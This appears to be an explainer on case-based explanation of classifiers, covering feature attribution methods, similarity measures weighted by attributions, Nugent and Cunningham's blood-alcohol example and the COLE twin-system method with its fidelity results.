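# Explaining a classification by retrieving training examples with similar feature attributions

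## Background: explaining a classification by features or by past cases

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into classes, such as bank transactions into fraudulent and legitimate, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Developers train it on past examples with known labels, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs mostly agree with those labels. After training, the model gives any new input a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network, or a collection of several hundred decision trees, that score depends on far too many numbers for anyone to tell from them why the model made its prediction. Explainable AI is the field that develops methods for finding usable reasons for such predictions. One family of methods explains a prediction by showing the user training examples that the model treated similarly, meaning that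 each feature of the input contributed a similar amount to the output.

### Two answers to "why this output?"

Suppose a hospital's model rates a patient as high-risk, and the doctor asks why. One kind of answer is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. For example, blood pressure might have added 0.20, age added 0.15, and a normal kidney test subtracted 0.05. The other kind is one or more past patients with similar records. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) pairs the question "which features matter?" with the question of which past patients the case resembles, and treats the answers as complementary. In an explanation by past cases, the new patient is the query, the stored records (usually the training set) are the case base, and the record shown to the doctor is the retrieved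 case.

Both answers leave something out. A list of feature scores doesn't show whether the model is usually right about patients like this one. The list can also be too long to use. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that it is unreasonable to expect users to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight. A retrieved case shows the doctor what happened to the earlier patient, but not which parts of the case matter. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) gives the example of two things that are both red and round. A person may think they were matched by colour when the model used shape. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) makes the related criticism that an explanation should ideally address why a system reached one outcome over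 another, which a set of similar cases doesn't do.

### Feature attribution, starting from a linear model

The simplest place to see a contribution is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In a linear model, feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ. These products form the contribution vector c = w∘x, where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) reports that practitioners regularly look at these products when they debug a linear model.

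A model of loan default might have a weight of 0.3 per missed payment and −0.1 per year in the current job. An applicant with two missed payments and five years in the job gets contributions of +0.6 and −0.5. For an applicant with no missed payments, that feature contributes zero, although its weight is still 0.3. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, use this difference to separate contribution from sensitivity. Sensitivity, measured here by the weight alone, is how strongly the output would react to a change in the feature, while contribution also depends on whether the feature is present.

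The contribution wᵢxᵢ measures each feature from zero. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, measure from the average instead, so for independent features the contribution in a linear model becomes wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where E[xᵢ] is the mean of feature i. If the average applicant has eight years in the job, then five years contributes −0.1 × (5 − 8) = +0.3, which counts toward default, whereas measured from zero it contributes −0.1 × 5 = −0.5, which counts against it. Both numbers are correct, because the first compares the applicant with someone who has the average time in the job and the second with someone who has none.

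A nonlinear model has no fixed weight by which to multiply each feature's value. The obvious substitute is the gradient, the slope of the output as one feature changes, but it can miss a feature's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so multiplying slope by value assigns x a contribution of zero, even though only x could have raised the output. Five widely used methods calculate contributions in other ways.

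LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many copies of the input with random parts removed and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original input. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions, and they can mislead if the classifier is highly nonlinear even near the input.

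SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the input's features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. The number of evaluations needed for an exact calculation doubles with each added feature, so people mostly use approximations or shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

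Integrated gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, uses a baseline input chosen by the user, such as an all-black image. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the query and multiplies each feature's total change by its average gradient along the line to get its contribution. For the flattening function above, with a baseline of 0 and a query of 2, the average slope is one half, so x gets the full credit of 2 × 1/2 = 1.

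*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward through a neural network from the output score. LRP divides the score among the neurons that fed the output, in proportion to each one's contribution, then repeats this layer by layer while keeping the total constant. For an image, this gives each pixel a score, and the scores can be shown as a heatmap over the image.

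DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), also works backward from the output. It runs the network on the query and on a reference input, then traces the difference between the two outputs back through the differences in each neuron's activation. A feature can therefore get credit even where the gradient is zero.

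Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write all five methods as a sum of one term per feature and say that the methods differ in how they compute the terms. Their example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature one half with a baseline of (0, 0), but gives (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0), because only the second feature changes along the path. They conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions. When contribution vectors are used to look up similar cases, the coordinates of every case therefore depend on a decision made before the search.

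### Precedents, prototypes and what they can explain

Retrieval uses older and simpler methods. The k-nearest neighbours method (k-NN) stores the labelled examples, measures the distance from the query to each of them and returns the k closest. When used as a classifier, it predicts the most common label among those k. Case-based reasoning is the broader practice of solving a new problem by starting from an old one. Poché and colleagues describe its standard cycle, which goes back to Aamodt and Plaza: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution where it doesn't fit, and retain whatever may help later. Systems that explain another model generally need only the retrieval step.

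Keane and Kenny (2019) illustrate this in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* with a network that predicts house prices. The explanation for a predicted price is, in effect, that other houses with very similar features have similar prices. Which houses are retrieved depends on how much weight each feature gets in the comparison. Location matters more to the price than floor space, so a search that weighted them equally could return a house of similar size in a different part of town.

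Houses retrieved in this way are precedents, individual past cases chosen because they resemble the query. Lawyers in common-law countries also argue from precedent, and *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* notes that they cite similar cases with the opposite outcome as well as ones with a similar outcome. A prototype, by contrast, is an example or piece of an image that represents many members of a class whatever the query is, like the specimen photograph in a field guide to birds. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, observes that some studies use "case-based reasoning" when their prototypes are only patches cut from training scans. It reserves "case-based" for prototypes that can be traced back to a whole patient.

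Prototypes are often part of the model itself, which makes the explanation built-in. For example, a patient might resemble one prototype with short survival and another with moderate survival, and the model's risk estimate is a weighted combination of those similarities. A post hoc explanation is produced after training by a procedure that plays no part in the decision. Most retrieval of precedents for neural networks is post hoc, which is practical because the model doesn't have to be rebuilt.

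An explanation built into a model's computation is not always accurate, because it may not determine the output. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) found in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* that several inputs can share the same prototype explanation and still get different predictions.

Keane and Kenny use a distinction from a review by Sørmo, Cassens and Aamodt between transparency, which explains how a system reached its answer, and justification, which explains why the answer is a good one. For a plain k-NN classifier, showing the neighbours does both, since they are the ones that voted. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) places the cases it retrieves for a neural network much closer to justification, which seems right because the network doesn't retrieve cases to produce its output.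 Matching cases by feature contributions brings the explanation somewhat closer to describing the model, because the contributions come from the model. It still doesn't establish that training on the retrieved case influenced the output, a question addressed by separate techniques called training-data attribution.

### Four ways to measure the distance

*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) gives four formulas for measuring how similar two cases are, all variants of straight-line (Euclidean) distance. In these formulas, q is the query, x is a case in the case base, and φᵢ(x) is the contribution of feature i to the model's output on x. Each formula sums over all features, which must first be put on a common scale so that the feature with the widest range of values doesn't dominate the distance.

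- Raw feature values: d(x, q) = √ Σ (xᵢ − qᵢ)²
- Values weighted by global importance: d(x, q) = √ Σ gᵢ (xᵢ − qᵢ)², where gᵢ is the average of |φᵢ| over the whole data set
- Values weighted by the query's own importance: d(x, q) = √ Σ |φᵢ(q)| (xᵢ − qᵢ)²
- Distance between contribution vectors: d(x, q) = √ Σ (φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(q))²

The raw distance does not use the model. Global weights are derived from the model, but they are averages, so a feature that matters a great deal for most inputs keeps its weight for a query where it contributed nothing. Weighting by the query's own importance corrects that. Only the contribution distance also depends on how the model arrived at its output on the stored case. Kenny and Keane based their algorithm COLE on this distance. *NObSP* (2026) compares contribution vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their length, so contributions of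 (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6) count as a perfect match.

In a linear model the contribution distance adds very little. With φ(x) = w∘x,

φ(x) − φ(q) = w∘x − w∘q = w∘(x − q)

and the distance is √ Σ wᵢ² (xᵢ − qᵢ)². This is just a weighted distance on the raw values, with the same weights wᵢ² for every query. Measuring contributions from the average changes nothing, because the average cancels in the subtraction. Global importance also gives fixed weights, proportional to |wᵢ| times the typical spread of the feature, so the two can rank cases differently, but only because they scale the features differently.

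The query's own feature importance is an exception if it comes from SHAP. It is then |wᵢ(qᵢ − E[qᵢ])|, which varies from query to query even in a linear model and is zero for any feature on which the query is average. The exception doesn't apply if the importance comes from the coefficients of a linear fit around the query, as in LIME-style methods, because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere.

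In a linear model, two inputs with the same contribution vector must have the same value on every feature the model uses. In a nonlinear model, these values often differ because the effective weight on a feature depends on where the input lies. Subtracting one input's contributions from another's therefore no longer reduces to a weighted difference in their feature values. Two very close inputs can have very different contributions, while two distant ones can have identical contributions.

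### A fraud score with a step at $10,000

Weerts and colleagues illustrate the point with a decision tree whose first rule tests whether a transaction exceeds $10,000. In a constructed version with numbers, a fraud model adds 0.4 to its score when the amount is over $10,000, and the bank raises an alert at 0.5. The query is a $10,500 payment whose other features add 0.2, so it scores 0.6 and an analyst has to review it. The case base holds two payments, one of $9,900 and one of $40,000, that match the query in everything but the amount.

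Measured from a small everyday payment, the amount contributes 0.4 to the query's score, 0.4 to the score of the $40,000 payment and nothing to that of the $9,900 payment. Suppose also that one payment in ten is over $10,000, which makes the global importance of the amount 0.04. The distances, with amounts left in dollars for readability, are:

| Distance from the $10,500 query | To the $9,900 case | To the $40,000 case |
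|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 600 | 29,500 |
| Weighted by global importance | 120 | 5,900 |
| Weighted by the query's own importance | 379 | 18,657 |
| Between contribution vectors | 0.4 | 0 |

The first three all return the $9,900 payment, and only the contribution distance returns the $40,000 payment. No weight could change which payment the first three return, because only one feature differs and a weight scales both gaps equally. Weights help when cases look far away only because they differ on a feature the model hardly uses.

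If the analyst sees the $9,900 payment, they learn how a nearly identical transaction turned out. If it was innocent, they have some reason to doubt the alert, since an extra $600 is unlikely to make the difference between an honest payment and a crime. But the model gave the $9,900 payment a score of 0.2 and raised no alert. Presenting it simply as "a similar case" wrongly suggests that the model treated the two payments alike. Poché and colleagues warn that users find it confusing when the model's prediction for a supposedly similar example differs from its prediction for the query.

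The same case is much more useful if the display also shows the two scores, because the analyst can then see that a $600 difference moved the score from 0.2 to 0.6. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites 2004 work by Doyle and colleagues in which cases near the boundary between classes often gave more insight than cases chosen purely for closeness. The $9,900 payment is both near the boundary and close to the case being explained.

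The $40,000 payment got the same score as the query for the same reasons. If it turned out to be a false alarm, the analyst has learned something about how far to trust this rule, which they could not have learned from the $9,900 payment. But they can't see how narrowly the query crossed the rule's threshold, and they may be puzzled that the two payments are being compared unless the screen also shows the contributions. The real risk of fraud may well differ between $10,500 and $40,000 even though the model treats them the same, in which case the outcome of the larger payment is weak evidence about the smaller one.

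Which case is retrieved also depends partly on luck. Every payment over $10,000 that matches the query on the other features has a contribution distance of exactly zero, so a $10,600 case, if there had been one, would have tied with the $40,000 case. A designer could break the tie by raw distance, and the analyst would then get a payment that looks like the query and that the model scored in the same way.

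## A blood-alcohol predictor explained by weighted past cases (2005)

The earliest systems of this kind differ mainly in how they use a trained neural network to measure similarity. In 1999 Caruana and colleagues proposed a method for a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. As Keane and Kenny describe it, the method treats the activations of the network's hidden layer, the neurons between input and output, as a patient's coordinates and retrieves the training patients at the smallest Euclidean distance. The paper reported no detailed results or user trials. The coordinates are also hard to explain to a doctor, because a hidden neuron doesn't correspond to anything as recognisable as age or blood pressure.

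Shin, Yun and colleagues (2000), in *A Hybrid Approach of Neural Network and Memory Based learning*, compared examples using only their input features. They calculated one weight per feature from the trained network, used the weights in a k-NN search, and presented the most similar examples as the explanation. One of their four weighting schemes, sensitivity, sets a feature to zero, measures how much the network's prediction changes, and averages the result over the training set. According to Phetkaew's review, *A Hybrid Approach of Neural Network and Memory-Based Learning to Data Mining*, the system gave no answer when the network and the k-NN search predicted different classes, so the retrieved cases also served as a check on the prediction.

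These weights are global. In 2004 Park and colleagues, from the same Korean group, found that weights calculated separately for each query worked markedly better. But they trained a network specially to produce those weights, so their method could not explain an existing ordinary network.

### From a query to a set of weights

In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) found a way to get local weights from any model using only its predictions. Their example was a neural network that estimated a person's blood-alcohol level from five features: body weight, gender, time spent drinking, units of alcohol consumed and size of the last meal. This network predicts a number rather than a class, but the method also works for classification. In *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) describe a version that uses logistic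 regression, the counterpart of linear regression for predicting classes.

The usual approach at the time was to train a decision tree or a set of rules to imitate the black box. Nugent and Cunningham cite a 1998 result by Domingos, whose imitation kept only 60% of the improvement that came from combining several models. A closer imitation generally needs a bigger tree, which is harder to read, while a retrieved case stays the same size however complex the model is.

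The system first makes artificial cases around the query. For each case, it changes only one feature, adding a controlled amount of noise if the feature is numeric or substituting another value if it is categorical. It then runs the network on the altered case and records the prediction. It repeats this several times for each feature, until it has enough cases to fit an accurate local model.

Next it fits a linear model to the artificial cases, giving more weight to those closer to the query. In symbols, it chooses the coefficients β that minimise

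Σⱼ K(zⱼ, q) · (f(zⱼ) − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢzⱼᵢ)²

where zⱼ is an artificial case, f(zⱼ) is the network's prediction for it, and K(zⱼ, q) is larger the closer zⱼ is to the query q. LIME later worked in much the same way.

Weighting cases by closeness matters because alcohol level rises after drinking and then falls. Suppose the level peaks at 60 minutes and the query is at 90 minutes, with a predicted level of 37.75. Artificial cases at 20, 80 and 100 minutes get predictions of 36, 39 and 36. An ordinary regression through all four points gives a slope of about +0.01 per minute, which wrongly implies that the level is still rising. If the distant case at 20 minutes gets almost no weight, the slope is about −0.15 per minute, which is the actual slope at 90 minutes.

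The system then searches the original training data with k-NN, weighting each feature by the size of its coefficient. This is the background section's distance weighted by the query's own importance, with |βᵢ| as the importance:

d(x, q) = √ Σ |βᵢ| (xᵢ − qᵢ)²

Finally, the system fills in a text template. It lists the features in order of coefficient size, leaving out any below a fixed threshold. It also puts the differences between the query and the retrieved case into the local linear model, and reports those that noticeably change the model's output.

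### Two men who drank, and two who didn't

Nugent and Cunningham print three sample explanations. These are the cases in Examples A and C:

| Feature | A: query | A: retrieved case | C: query | C: retrieved case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 79 | 70 | 73 | 69 |
| Time drinking (minutes) | 200 | 270 | 210 | 200 |
| Gender | Male | Male | Male | Male |
| Last meal | Lunch | Lunch | Lunch | Lunch |
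| Units of alcohol | 9.9 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Alcohol level | 26 (predicted) | 21 | 0 (predicted) | 0 |

In Example A, the generated text ranks the features in the order amount, duration, gender, weight and meal. It attributes the retrieved man's lower blood-alcohol level to his spending 70 minutes longer drinking and drinking 0.3 units less. He was also 9 kg lighter, which would normally mean a higher level, but the text omits this because body weight had little effect in the local model.

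Weight does appear in the text for Example B, where the two men match except that the retrieved man weighs 80 kg and the query man 85 kg. There it explains why the retrieved man's level was 14 when the network predicted 12 for the query. A difference of 5 kg could plausibly matter more in one part of the data than 9 kg in another. But the paper doesn't print the coefficients, so a reader can't check this or work out how much of the five-point gap in Example A comes from duration and how much from amount.

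Another problem with attributing the whole gap to differences between the men is that 26 is a prediction, while 21 is the retrieved man's recorded level. If the network had predicted 24 for him, the feature differences would account for only two of the five points, and the other three would be the network's error on his case. Showing the network's prediction for him next to his recorded level would make clear how much of the gap comes from each.

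Example C shows why the feature weights have to be local. Someone who has drunk nothing has an alcohol level of zero whatever their body weight, gender or last meal. The system alters one feature at a time, so when it changes the man's body weight, the amount he drank stays at zero and so does the prediction. Only changes to the amount change the prediction, so the text lists amount as the single important feature and reports no significant differences between the two men.

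Global weights would retrieve the wrong case for a non-drinker, because body weight and duration matter for most people in the data. Suppose the average weights are 0.5 for amount, 0.3 for duration and 0.2 for body weight, and each feature is scaled from 0 to 1. One stored case matches the non-drinking query on body weight and duration but had two units of alcohol, a difference of 0.1. A second case drank nothing but differs by 0.4 on duration and 0.5 on body weight. The squared distances are 0.005 and 0.098, so the search returns the drinker to explain a prediction of zero. With all the weight on amount, the stored non-drinker is at distance zero and is returned instead.

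In other models, the output may change only when two features change together. Because the system changes one feature at a time, it would give both a coefficient of zero. Nugent and Cunningham also added examples with zero units to the training data so that the network would learn this special case, and the man retrieved in Example C may be one of those additions. If so, that would weaken what they consider the great strength of explaining by cases, that the user gets real evidence.

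### When a shared feature counts against the prediction

McSherry pointed out in 2003 that a feature shared by two similar cases can count against the prediction, although users tend to assume that all shared features support it. If two people are both over the drink-drive limit and both ate a full meal, the meal is evidence against the prediction that they are over the limit. His system ProCon therefore told the user which feature values supported a class and which opposed it. It used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as separate evidence. Sørmo and Cassens replied that such a model may miss interactions between features, as when body weight matters only for people who have been drinking.

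Nugent and Cunningham took up McSherry's point, and their local coefficients are a reasonable answer to Sørmo and Cassens because they describe the model's behaviour near one query. The sign of a coefficient gives the direction of the effect, but in their sample texts Nugent and Cunningham use the signs only to explain differences. In Example A both men had lunch, and the text lists the meal as important without indicating whether it raised or lowered the prediction. McSherry's objection also covered shared values, and the printed explanations don't address that part of it.

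### Choosing a case nearer the boundary

Even with better weights, the nearest case may not be the best one to show. Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004), in *Explanation oriented retrieval*, argued that a case between the query and the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, can be more convincing. Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, illustrate this with a friend in a bar who tells you that you are too drunk to drive. She could cite someone just like you who was over the limit, but she would be more persuasive if she cited someone of your weight who had eaten as little as you, had drunk less, and was still over the limit. This is an a fortiori argument, because if that person was over the limit, you are all the more likely to be.

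By this standard, the man retrieved in Example A is a weak precedent. The levels in the paper look like readings on the breathalyser scale that Bridge and Cummins used, on which 36 or more is over the limit, so the man in the query, at 26, would be under it. A more convincing precedent for him would be someone who drank more and was still under the limit. The retrieved man drank slightly less over a longer time, so it is not surprising that he was under it.

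Doyle and colleagues found such cases using curves drawn by an expert, which score how useful a difference in each feature is for explaining each class. For someone predicted to be over the limit, a stored case with fewer units scores higher than one with more. With five features and two classes, the expert may have to draw ten curves. Bridge and Cummins avoided this work by using the classifier's existing similarity measure. Their method, KLEOR, first finds the case most similar to the query that belongs to the other class and lies across the boundary, here called the near miss. It then looks for a case of the query's own class close to the near miss. They tested three versions with a k-NN classifier on data from 127 people in Dublin pubs.

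| Version | Which case of the query's class it shows | Preferred to the expert-curve method (30 people) | No suitable case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Miss | The one most similar to the near miss | 27 to 2 | 20% |
| Global-Sim | The same, but only among cases more similar to the query than the near miss is | 21 to 6 | 41% |
| Attr-Sim | The one with the most features individually closer to the query than the near miss is | 22 to 6 | 24% |

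The 30 people were staff and students, who saw a prediction with two possible explanations and chose the more convincing one. When KLEOR found no suitable case, it used the nearest case of the query's class instead, but Bridge and Cummins left those cases out of the comparison. Their test therefore doesn't show that boundary cases make better explanations than nearest neighbours. The direct evidence for that is a smaller test by Doyle and colleagues, in which one expert preferred the boundary case in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

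A persuasive case could make a wrong prediction harder to notice, but all the predictions shown to the 30 people were correct, so the results can't show how often that would happen. Bridge and Cummins also note that cases near the boundary are more likely to contain errors, so choosing the most marginal case may select a faulty record. The case may also be marginal on some features and not on others. For example, someone who was over the limit after drinking less than the person in the query may also have eaten a smaller meal, which weakens the argument that the person in the query is over the limit.

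### Weights taken only from the query

Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues later objected, in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, that Nugent and Cunningham give no theoretical reason for using regression coefficients in a similarity measure. The choice can affect which cases count as nearest. Suppose one step on feature A moves the prediction by 4 and one step on feature B moves it by 1. With the distance above, a case one step away on A is as far from the query as a case two steps away on B, since 4 × 1² = 1 × 2², even though these differences move the prediction by 4 and by 2. Squaring the coefficients would put the case that differs on B closer, which is better for finding cases with similar predictions.

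A feature's coefficient also measures sensitivity, not contribution. In the earlier fraud example with a step at $10,000, noise of up to $400 around the $10,500 payment never crosses the threshold, so the amount gets no weight in the search. Noise of up to $1,000 can cross it, which gives the amount a positive weight. The designer's choice of noise can therefore determine which case the user sees.

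Nugent and Cunningham also did not test the explanations on users. They themselves judged the three examples convincing, because the feature information matched an intuitive understanding of drinking and added something to the retrieved case. Alcohol is a favourable subject for such a judgement because most readers already know roughly how the features should behave. Users without that knowledge of their own field would have to take the ranking on trust.

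The weights come only from the query, so the search can also return a case for which the network made a different prediction, or the same prediction for other reasons. In tests reported in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, contribution vectors reproduced a network's predictions more often than this weighting did.

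## Twin systems: finding cases by feature contributions in neural networks

Nugent and Cunningham analysed the network's behaviour only around the query. *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* introduced Contributions Oriented Local Explanations (COLE), which also analyses the network at every stored case. COLE replaces the query and each stored case with a vector of feature contributions before the search.

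Kenny and Keane designed COLE for what they call a twin system, a neural network paired with a k-NN retriever that uses the same data. The network makes the predictions and the retriever finds cases to explain them. In their survey of such systems, Keane and Kenny add that the two must run as separate modules, and that the retriever's search must use some description of what the network has learned, usually its feature weights. This definition excludes the many pipelines in which a network extracts features and k-NN then makes the prediction. They read 90 papers in full and found 34 that fitted the definition, describing 21 different systems, the oldest from 1999. The 2019 work therefore named an existing idea, and added the use of contribution vectors and a way to score how closely a retriever follows its network.

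### COLE, line by line

Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT.

For any input x, the attribution method can fill in a table A(x) with one row per class and one column per feature. The entry in row k and column i is the contribution of feature i to the network's output for class k. COLE then works as follows:

1. Start an empty list for the training inputs and another for the test inputs.
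2. Run the network on the first training input and note the class it predicts, k(x).
3. Calculate the table A(x), keep only row k(x), and add that row to the training list. This is the input's contribution vector.
4. Repeat for every other training input, then do the same for the test inputs.
5. Run ordinary k-NN on the two lists. Each training vector keeps the label of the case it came from.

Some two-class networks have only one output, the probability of one of the classes. Their table has a single row, so there is nothing to select in step 3.

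Written out, the distance between a stored case x and a query q is

d(x, q) = √ Σᵢ (A(x)[k(x), i] − A(q)[k(q), i])²

The row for a stored case contains the feature contributions toward the class that the network predicts for it, which may differ from its recorded label. When the network puts x and q in different classes, the formula subtracts contributions toward one class from contributions toward another. A feature that contributes strongly to "cat" in one image and to "dog" in the other can then look like a match. Usually, though, the two rows differ a great deal, so the distance between the cases is large.

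### Image networks and the last hidden layer

Comparing contributions pixel by pixel would work poorly for this search, because shifting a digit three pixels to the left moves its contributions to different pixels. Two almost identical images can then end up far apart.

A convolutional network, the usual kind for images at the time, first passes the image through layers that detect local patterns such as edges and curves. It then combines the results in fully connected layers, where each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Kenny and Keane treat the neurons of the first fully connected layer as the image's features, like the columns in a table of loan applicants. They calculate each neuron's contribution to the output, which gave each image 128 or 1,000 coordinates in their experiments.

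If no other hidden layer stands between these features and the output, the calculation is very simple. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, write the whole network as

f(I) = xW + b

where I is the image, x is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, W holds the weights from that layer to the classes, and b is a constant for each class. The contribution of neuron i to class k is its activation times one weight:

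cᵢ = xᵢ · Wᵢₖ

This version is called COLE-HP after the Hadamard product, the result of multiplying two lists entry by entry. It needs no approximation, because the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the class score. When there are more layers between the feature layer and the output, as in the networks that Kenny and Keane trained themselves, the retriever needs a method such as DeepLIFT to trace the output back through them.

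The last step of the network is linear, so the background section's result for linear models applies to it. For two images that the network assigns to the same class k, the COLE-HP distance is √ Σ Wᵢₖ² (xᵢ − qᵢ)², which is a distance between activations with weights fixed for that class. The method differs from weighted activation matching only when the network assigns the two images to different classes.

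### Two candidates for a handwritten 4

Suppose a network tells 4s from 9s using three neurons in its last hidden layer. The weights leading to "4" are (2, −1, 0.5), those leading to "9" are (−1, 2, 0.5), and the constants are zero.

| | Activations | Score for "4" | Score for "9" | Contributions to the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (0.6, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.50 | (1.2, −0.5, 0.10) |
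| Case A | (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.80 | (−0.5, 1.2, 0.10) |
| Case B | (0.6, 0.5, 0.9) | 1.15 | 0.85 | (1.2, −0.5, 0.45) |

A plain search on activations returns case A, which the network classifies as a 9, because case A is 0.14 from the query and case B is 0.70 away. COLE-HP compares contributions instead and returns case B, which is 0.35 from the query by that measure, while case A is 2.40 away.

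Case B is the better match. It differs from the query only in the third neuron, which adds the same amount to both class scores and so can't affect which is higher. The score for "4" is 0.30 above the other class's score for both the query and case B.

The search returned case B instead of case A because the retriever used the weights for "9", the class the network had predicted for case A, to calculate case A's contributions. Discounting the third neuron doesn't explain the result. If the retriever had calculated every vector for "4", the class of the query, case A's contributions would have been (1.0, −0.6, 0.1), only 0.22 from the query, and the search would have returned case A again.

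The retriever could have found case B without that information. Subtracting each neuron's contribution to "9" from its contribution to "4" cancels the third neuron. Case B is then at distance zero and case A at 0.42.

### Agreement on tables and on images

To compare ways of weighting features, Kenny and Keane had the retriever predict classes from the labels of the nearest cases. The agreement score is the share of test inputs on which it predicts the same class as the network. They chose data with many features, on which unweighted k-NN did relatively badly and a neural network did better. They also removed every training case that the network misclassified, so that the labels in the case base matched the network's decisions. They reasoned that if adding the network's feature weights closed the gap between the retriever and the network, the weights must be faithful to the network.

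The first experiment used small networks with one hidden layer on seven tabular datasets. The table leaves out four of the eight methods tested.

| Dataset | Classes | Unweighted k-NN | Global sensitivity weights | Local linear weights | DeepLIFT contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 positions | More than two | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| Thyroid disease | More than two | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
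| Nursery applications | More than two | 0.790 | 0.966 | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| Adult census | Two | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Credit default | Two | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Bank marketing | Two | 0.936 | 0.964 | 0.934 | 0.967 |
| Breast cancer | Two | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.930 | 0.983 |
| Mean | | 0.911 | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.990 |

Kenny and Keane used the LIME code library to run Nugent and Cunningham's 2005 method, which uses local linear weights. It did worse on average than the global sensitivity weights that Shin's group had used in 2000. This counts against the view that local weights are better simply because they are local, and suggests that the gain came from something particular to contribution vectors.

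The choice of attribution method mattered much less. DeepLIFT averaged 0.990, integrated gradients 0.987 and layer-wise relevance propagation 0.979. These gaps are too small to rank the three, because the experiment used one train-test split per dataset and some of the test sets were small. The breast cancer scores rise in steps of about 0.0175, which fits a test set of 57 patients, so DeepLIFT's lead over integrated gradients on that dataset (0.983 to 0.965) is probably a difference of one patient.

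The second experiment used images. The unweighted search compared raw activations in the feature layer, much as Caruana and colleagues had proposed in 1999, and the weighted search compared DeepLIFT contributions from the same layer. Both searches used only the nearest case.

| Images | Features | Activations | DeepLIFT contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 128 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
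| MNIST-Fashion (clothing) | 128 | 0.952 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 128 | 0.811 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.783 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, with a pre-trained network | 1,000 | 0.705 | 0.984 |
| Mean | | 0.849 | 0.996 |

The last row shows the hardest test. Kenny and Keane extracted features with InceptionResNetV2, a 572-layer network trained on a different and much larger set of photographs, and trained a small network to classify them. The nearest case's label differed from the network's prediction for nearly 30% of images when cases were retrieved by activations, but for fewer than 2% when they were retrieved by contributions.

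All this ran on a MacBook Pro. Calculating the contributions took about 40 seconds for the 67,557 Connect-4 positions, with 126 features each, and about 110 minutes for 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 features each. The system has to do this only once. After that, converting a new query into contributions took less than 30 seconds, and the search took less than 0.05 seconds.

Kenny and Keane published a follow-up in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2021. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) summarise the 2019 and 2021 tests, which covered classification and the prediction of quantities with a variety of networks. They judged that contributions consistently led to good explanatory cases. Kenny's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), concludes that twin systems had the highest fidelity to the network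 among the state-of-the-art methods it compared.

### A 6 read as a 0, and a map of the gap in a 4

In the first of two MNIST examples, the image system's network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The system retrieves three training cases that are all labelled 0 but look a lot like 6s. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019), a short overview, concludes that the network's answer was reasonable because its training data contained zeros of this kind.

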